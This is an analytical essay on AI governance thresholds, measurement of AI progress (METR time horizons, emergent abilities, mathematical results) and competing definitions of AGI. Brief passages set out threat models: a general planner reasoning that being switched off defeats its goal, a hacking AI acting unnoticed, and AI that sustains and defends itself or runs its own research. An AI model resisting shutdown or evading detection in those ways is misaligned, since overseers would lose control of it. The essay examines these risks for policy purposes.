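Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first reacted badly to the new policy. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic would still largely be assessing its own compliance. But they had never thought a pause was likely. The old policy contained an escape clause, which at first covered only extreme emergencies and later any case where a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In the end they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz was harsher, and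 wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments in favour of arguments it found reasonable.

The collective-action argument is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but it doesn't explain every change in Anthropic's policy. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if its competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if it has a clear lead or its competitors strengthen theirs. It still promises to delay development in those two cases, and it publishes regular risk reports, so people can at least learn that a risk is high even if Anthropic goes ahead.

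Changing the policy didn't remove the need for definitions. One remaining threshold applies to AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI's abilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would remain uncrossed if AI tools only kept progress at its former pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half. The tools would have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been without them, but Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. The company concedes that this has proved difficult to define.

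Anthropic has since moved back towards slowing down, though by a different method. In June, it wanted developers to establish a way to pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, but warned that slowing down alone could backfire (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slower race to superintelligence. On 30 November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

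That pause covers release but not development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as still calling a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable." Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Amodei's essay does propose a new line for legislators, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. To set that limit, legislators would have to define a quantity that Anthropic has struggled to define for itself.

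### Lines in law

Because danger is hard to measure, legislators often base the line on something easier to measure, or at least easier to list. Such a line is a proxy for danger, and it fails when it leaves out dangerous systems or includes safe ones. Some contracts and official documents instead base the line on the term AGI or superintelligence.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities," and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Training computation is a convenient proxy for ability because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

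But the computation needed for a given ability changes every year. If better algorithms cut it to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, far below the line. The count also leaves out the ability a model gains by thinking for longer when it answers, and a specialised biology model could be dangerous after much less training. Meanwhile, more and more ordinary models cross the line as computing gets cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, and 10,000 chips finish them in a month.

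The Act allows for some of this. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the line, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line or move the line itself. A presumption that can be rebutted suits a noisy proxy better than an absolute rule, although someone still has to notice a dangerous model that falls below the line.

New York's RAISE Act draws its line at $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2027, large developers of frontier models above that line will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to afford compliance and, more loosely, for how many people its models could affect, but it is a poor proxy for what those models can do. A laboratory could raise $10 billion from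 investors, sell nothing and use a very powerful model entirely in-house, the situation that worried Barak. A company whose sales collapse could also drop below the line while its models remain just as dangerous. The line protects small firms from paperwork, but a legislator who wants to cover every dangerous developer needs a second test based on the models.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would forbid superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. These traits are a proxy for being close to superintelligence, and banning them creates a buffer by setting the legal limit below the point of danger. The magazine *Reason* objected in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that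 the ban would cover existing systems.

This objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to forbid only a future danger, but some supporters of the bill may be happy for it to cover current systems, since it would also pause advanced AI development. AI ability is uneven, so a system can show one alarming trait while remaining far from superintelligence overall. Requiring several traits at once would reduce false alarms, but a system might become dangerous before it had them all. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This ban would not affect many current uses of AI, but its drafters would have to decide how much of the building an AI may do.

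## Has AI progress been smooth?

Up to late 2026 AI improved very quickly but without an enormous jump, and progress probably sped up in the last year. How smooth the record looks depends a good deal on the scale used. Measurements of this progress bear on the main factual disagreement between Yudkowsky, who expects capability to jump, and gradualists such as Christiano and Barak. Enforcing a law that limits how fast AI may improve itself also requires such measurements, because somebody has to be able to tell when the improvement speeds up.

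### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gathered data on 38 trends, such as the longest bridge span and the fastest Atlantic crossing, and measured each jump by how many years early it came. For example, if a record has been rising by 3 units a year and then gains 330 units in five years, it has made 110 years of progress in five, a jump of 105 years. The investigation classed jumps of at least 100 years as large, and called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

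Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained a large, robust jump, and ten events produced all of these jumps. But the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general should be lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. The post supposes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

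It isn't clear how to apply these figures to AI. The trends averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years, which implies about a 1% chance in a decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, which implies about a 13% chance over ten data points. AI produces several new data points a year.

A ten-year threshold is also very high for a field that moves this fast. A measure that doubles every four months doubles 30 times in ten years, so it would have to grow a billionfold at once to count as a ten-year jump. A one-year jump would be an eightfold increase. AI Impacts would not count it, but it could use up all the time a government had set aside to prepare.

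The history is more useful for showing how jumps happen. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. Planes had gradually gained speed and range since 1903, but they couldn't compete with ocean liners until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped, although neither the speed nor the range of planes did, and anyone following both could have expected the jump.

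Yudkowsky's favourite example, the nuclear bomb, was a jump in explosive energy per kilogram. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar.

World output has jumped less often. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) identifies only two times when growth sped up abruptly enough to count as fast by Christiano's doubling test, and on longer timescales than his. Both were before 3000 BC, when the records are sparse.

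### Emergent abilities

In 2022, language models also seemed to improve in jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did well. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion parameters. If nobody could predict such abilities from smaller models, the next model might unexpectedly have a dangerous one.

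In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed apparent jumps in ability to how the tests were scored. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of these jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when they rescored it by how much of each answer was wrong. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

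The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the AI must get every one right, and its errors are independent.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

When accuracy per step rises by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, the success rate on the whole task rises more than a hundredfold. The last column also shows how steady progress can make AI capable of much longer tasks, since halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can complete.

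Scoring doesn't explain every sudden improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared test results with loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tests, models of different sizes stayed at guessing level until their loss fell below roughly the same value, and then improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. So some abilities may really have a threshold, though loss itself falls smoothly and can give some warning.

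Which score matters depends on the danger. If a hacking AI has to take 50 steps unnoticed and one mistake gives it away, the all-or-nothing score matters, and a modest gain in accuracy does take the risk from negligible to likely. If failed attempts have no consequences, even a 0.5% chance of success is dangerous, because a thousand independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The AI might also learn to check its work. Noticing every failed step and retrying it once would raise its accuracy per step from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing the task from 0.5% to 61%, even though it is no better at getting a step right the first time.

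A developer who tracks accuracy per step can see this coming. One who only counts completed attacks will probably be surprised.

### Time horizons

METR introduced the best-known measure of AI progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times skilled professionals on software tasks and has AIs attempt the same tasks. For each AI it then fits a curve:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

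Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, α is higher for more capable AIs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, the *t* at which success and failure are equally likely, is 2^(α/β).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is how long the tasks take people, and AI is usually several times faster. The even odds of success are an average across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

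In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated how fast the leading horizon was growing.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth is faster in the later periods, which suggests a break in the trend around 2024. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It predicted that growth would slow again once companies were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning.

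Some of the break, however, may come from how progress is measured. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so changing the tasks (and some of the models) made progress look considerably faster. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AIs. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

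METR estimated time horizons of under 4 minutes for the early versions of GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so leading models were crossing the easy stretch at about the time growth seemed to speed up. But ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon kept doubling roughly every 135 days in 2025, after the leading models had left that stretch. Some of the speed-up is therefore probably real. The same post noted that progress that year involved no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up their training.

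The error bars have grown along with the time horizons. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That interval spans about 3.6 doublings, or sixteen months of progress at the post-2023 rate, so a jump worth half a year could easily go undetected. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

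METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that METR's reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of one model's apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is harder to know how long the growth will last. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off,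 to METR's data. METR objects that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, and gave a doubling time of four months for the original plot. Models did less well on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

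### A jump or a steeper slope?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score doesn't rely on one set of tasks, but a point has no plain meaning, unlike an hour of human work.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which METR used in an eleven-week investigation at the company into whether AI was speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

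METR's overall conclusion was that the pace on well-specified tasks had about doubled. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Average progress could speed up because of a single jump or a sustained increase in pace. Suppose an index that used to rise 15 points a year rises 29 in the latest year. The extra 14 points could have come all at once from a single large model, or gradually from faster research. The index should rise by about 15 points again next year if there was a single jump, but by 29 or more if research is faster.

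dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a mixture fits quite well, with a jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. A jump alone does not fit.

Mythos is the clearest recent candidate for a jump. Anthropic restricted access to its preview version in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. At METR's post-2023 rate, seven months is 1.6 doublings, or roughly a threefold increase. That is far smaller than the step from TNT to the atomic bomb, but a bank that had planned its defences around the trend would have had seven months less to prepare than it expected.

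The jump may have had an ordinary cause. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. If so, Anthropic had brought forward some future progress by spending more, and couldn't keep doing this at the same rate. He also considered that the result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind on the index and was catching up. None of these explanations requires a new kind of intelligence, but if the first is right, one company can produce a modest jump by deciding to train a much bigger model.

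Whether progress shows a break can depend on the measure. In late 2026, OpenAI's data on perplexity, another measure of how well a model predicts text, departed from their trend, while Epoch's index and a similar one from METR did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use a longer output. If so, a model could be much better at predicting text without gaining as much from extended reasoning.

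Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but nobody has shown that each extra point on a test is the same increase in ability. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not whether the improvement is large or small. Lewis is probably right that no scale measures capability in general. For planning, though, people can often ask about quantities that have their own units, such as how many months early an ability arrived or how much an attack now costs.

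### Tasks inside the companies

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that the share of real research tasks its agents completed unaided doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

The doubling from 23% to 46% is consistent with steady progress, though two readings can't show that progress was steady. When underlying progress is steady, a success rate rises slowly near 0% and 100% and fastest in the middle. On the log-odds scale that METR uses, the doubling is a gain of about 1.05. Equal gains of that size would take a success rate from 9% to 23%, 46%, 71% and 87%.

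The average also combines very different success rates. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. An overall score can rise smoothly even when different kinds of work are automated at very different times.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal time horizons with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. These gaps are a good reason not to read a test horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because real research tasks are messier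 than METR's.

### Famous theorems

Mathematics seems to offer the strongest evidence of a jump in AI progress. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). The same month, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

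A proof either works or doesn't, so a count of solved problems gives no credit for partial progress. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems whose difficulty follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and an AI solves every problem below its own level. If its level rises steadily from 70 to 75, 80, 85 and 90, the total it has solved goes from 1 to 6, 23, 67 and 159, so outsiders would see almost no solutions at first and then a great many.

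Announcements can also bunch results together. OpenAI published hundreds of results on 6 October, but AI had already disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by July. The autumn's advance also came from more than one company. Anthropic posted its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and its model had found the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release.

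One of the October results shows how much a yes-or-no measure of progress can differ from a graded one. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A standard assumption in the theory of algorithms was that the running time must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted this with a proof that came from an internal Anthropic model. The proof lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, that saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, which a programmer would hardly notice.

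To find out whether mathematical ability jumped, we would need a graded measure, such as how long a person takes to solve a problem. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses this measure to calculate METR-style horizons for a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. But it only works for problems that people have solved, because nobody knows how long a person would have needed to prove a theorem that no one had been able to prove.

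A better test would give a series of older and newer models the same famous problem, with the same computing budget, and count how many of the proof's key steps each one needs as hints. If successive models need eight hints, then five, then two, then none, ability rose gradually until it was enough to prove the theorem. If they need eight, eight, eight and none, ability jumped. We can't tell these cases apart just by looking at which theorems have been solved. The older models must not have seen the published proof in training. Researchers could also record the cost of each proof and the number of failed attempts.

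### Once AI does the research

People who expect a sharp takeoff mostly expected it to come after AI became good at AI research. Some admit that the smooth progress so far has mildly surprised them, but they don't think it refutes their view. Suppose someone initially considered the sharp and graded views equally likely, and thought a smooth record so far had a 60% chance if the sharp view was right and a 90% chance if the graded view was. After seeing the smooth record, they should still give the sharp view a 40% chance of being right.

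The period that matters more may have begun. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed it. But the estimated speedup is 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether the company has done so.

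Cotra also explains why a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. If each used to contribute half, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress without extra experiments takes nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough guess is ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

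Cotra notes that if this speedup feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But the loop could slow down if new ideas become scarce or experiments become the bottleneck. It would favour the gradualists if the pace stays near double while AI does more and more of the work, and Yudkowsky if the pace goes from two times to four and then eight.

METR's measurements mostly cover tasks with clear answers, but research also depends on choosing what to work on, which models still do poorly. If judgement is what limits research, it could matter in the way range did for aeroplanes. It might improve gradually for years, and the pace of research could still jump when models become good enough to choose their own experiments. Forecasters who want warning of such a jump should track judgement separately, even while the time horizon stays on trend.

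## Is there a line between narrow and general AI?

AI's judgement and its coding can improve at different rates, so no single label fully describes how capable AI has become. People argue most about the label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The line between narrow and general AI was useful before any general system existed, because it directed attention to the right kind of system. It is now a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous, since current models far outperform people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy.

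### What the line was for

A chess program can beat the world champion and still be unable to play draughts, let alone design a virus. By about 2000, people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). In 2001, some researchers planning a book wanted a name for the field's original goal, a machine with the full range of human intelligence. They considered "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence" before Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Yudkowsky took part in the discussion. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 paper about nanotechnology and international security, but hardly anyone had noticed.

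People who worried about danger from AI cared about transfer, the use of a skill learned on one task for a different one. A chess program can't stop its owner from switching it off, because it only calculates moves on the board. A system that plans well in general could work out that it won't reach its goal if somebody switches it off. Yudkowsky was also describing transfer when he remarked that humans built nuclear plants with brains that had evolved for chipping handaxes.

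No machine had this ability in 2001, so researchers couldn't study it in one. Anyone judging by the most impressive AI of the day, game-playing programs, would have found nothing to fear. The distinction between narrow and general AI gave researchers a reason to think about systems that didn't exist yet, and they were right to focus on general ones. The models with the most alarming hacking skills in 2026, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, are general-purpose models that can also draft a contract.

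But the distinction between narrow and general AI also suggested that the first general system would arrive on a particular day. That is easy to believe if the only examples are a chess program and a human being, but the distinction is much harder to apply to OpenAI's GPT-5, which knows more facts than any person and can't remember yesterday's conversation unless other software stores it.

### A grid of breadth and depth

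In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme with two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares the scheme to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the upper levels. A general system is "Competent" if it matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. The level below these is "Emerging". The Go program AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

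The levels are demanding because they compare AI with skilled adults. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. An AI could be better than the average person at accountancy, law and plumbing design and still be worse than most accountants, lawyers and plumbing engineers. Todd notes that the 2025 update of the DeepMind paper still put the best systems at "Emerging".

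The phrase "most tasks" is a problem, though. Suppose a system's percentiles among skilled adults on ten tasks are 99, 99, 98, 97, 95, 92, 70, 55, 30 and 5.

| Tasks on which it must reach the level | Its level |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | Expert |
| 8 of 10 | Competent |
| 9 of 10 | Emerging |

Every row describes the same system. If it scores at the 99th percentile on hacking and other tasks, and at the 5th only on filling in forms, a reader told just that it is "Emerging" will badly misjudge what it can do.

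*Defining AI Agents* reports another objection, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that the DeepMind grid grades performance finely but sorts generality into just two classes, narrow and general. This leaves half of the problem the grid was meant to solve. Their alternative grades generality in five levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the grid as a first step and builds on it by listing the separate cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

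### Ten separate scores

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already scored two models in this way in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's cognitive ability. To make this testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on human test results. They took ten broad abilities from the theory and assigned ten points to each.

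| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 gained 30 points, 19 of them in mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, which includes everyday tasks such as recalling the name of someone you met yesterday.

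The total can hide a gap like this. A system that scores 9 out of 10 on every ability gets 90%, and so does one that scores 10 on nine abilities and 0 on memory storage. The second would be like a brilliant employee who arrives each morning with no memory of the job. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and recommend publishing the full set of scores.

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would separate the two systems: the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) is 9 for the first and 0 for the second. But this rule is too strict, because a deaf physicist would score close to zero on auditory processing and nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

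The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to about 51%. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) uses a total above 95% as the threshold for AGI. Under the original weights, this excludes a system with no memory storage, which can't score more than 90%, but admits one with only slightly more than half of the memory points if it gets full marks elsewhere.

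Even the score for a single ability may reflect several different skills. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when the puzzles were described in text. The models could apparently reason well enough but had trouble interpreting the images. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close this gap and most of the others, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough, perhaps about as large as the first reasoning models in 2024.

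In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Results on a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, suggest that AI has changed a lot since those models and that performance depends heavily on memory. The test puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions and measures how efficiently it learns to play. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. When OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns, it scored 99.9% and typically needed fewer moves than people did.

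Other software can partly make up for an ability that an AI system lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. That warning is fair for jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience, but a workaround that lasts three days may be enough to make a system dangerous.

### Services instead of a single mind

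In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether general ability has to sit inside one system. He objected that people studying superintelligence had mostly pictured a mind inside a rational agent that pursues goals. He preferred to start from how AI systems come into existence.

In the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argues that AI research and development is a collection of tasks that AI can gradually automate. This automation speeds up AI development, which yields systems for more and more other tasks. Eventually there are AI services for everything people want done, including developing new services. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". In an EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that "comprehensive" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI, and that agents are useful products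 of such a technology rather than its centre.

Large language models fit this picture only partly. A single model now does thousands of jobs that Drexler's readers might have expected to require thousands of specialised services. In his retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler still holds that general intelligence can be a property of a flexible system of services. Something like this happened in September 2026, when, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), one internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and checked it. Anyone evaluating Astra alone would have missed what OpenAI could do with both models. AI has also taken over much of AI research piece by piece, as Drexler described, while people still disagree about whether AGI exists.

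If Drexler is right, a regulator that inspects each new model for AGI should also look at what a company can do by combining its models, and above all at how much of its AI development the company has automated. The weakness in his account is that customers want agents. If people can order any service, someone can order an agent with lasting goals and assemble it from parts that are each harmless on their own.

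The three approaches treat gaps in a model's abilities differently. One example is a model that writes excellent attack code but forgets everything overnight. On the DeepMind grid, its level depends on how many tasks count as "most". Hendrycks and colleagues would give it a zero in the memory row. For Drexler, the missing memory matters less because another service can store the model's notes.

### Has AGI arrived?

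At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither named a definition or a test.

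In August 2025, the consultancy Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and divided it into four stages. Forrester's later *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra meets the first stage. Astra builds its own tools, including small programming libraries that it wrote during a game. It also learns, but only within a session. Collaboration is the weakest of the three abilities, since current models don't adapt to a colleague over months.

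Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria thirteen months in advance. But its first stage requires only that a system act effectively "within a specific domain" under close supervision, which is close to what others call narrow AI. Astra would probably fail the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues on memory storage alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that this kind of definition requires parity across the whole profile of abilities, so a jagged system can't pass. It also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether an ability counts if the AI uses it only when prompted.

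ARC Prize called Astra's near-perfect score on its test a major milestone but declined to call it AGI. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, one expert doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general". Better measurement won't resolve this kind of dispute, because Forrester and Hendrycks could agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

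### Dangerous before general

Astra is a good example of jaggedness. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Its reliability also drops on longer tasks. According to Huxiu, it succeeds 80% of the time on 70-minute tasks but only 50% of the time on 12-hour ones. An AI can therefore become dangerous well before it is reliable enough to employ, since a thief who can try again may tolerate a 50% failure rate that a hospital can't.

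Hendrycks and colleagues list several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could engineer a pandemic, another could attack power grids and banks, a third could sustain and defend itself indefinitely, and a fourth could do all AI research without people. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the 33 people behind their definition of AGI, warned that AI may already have dangerous capabilities.

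A government that waits for AGI before acting could act years too late. Suppose ten abilities each reach the human level at a random time over ten years, independently, and any one of four of these is enough to cause a disaster. On average, the first of the four arrives after 2 years and the last of the ten after 9.1, so a government that counts only all ten together as AGI would act about seven years after a disaster became possible.

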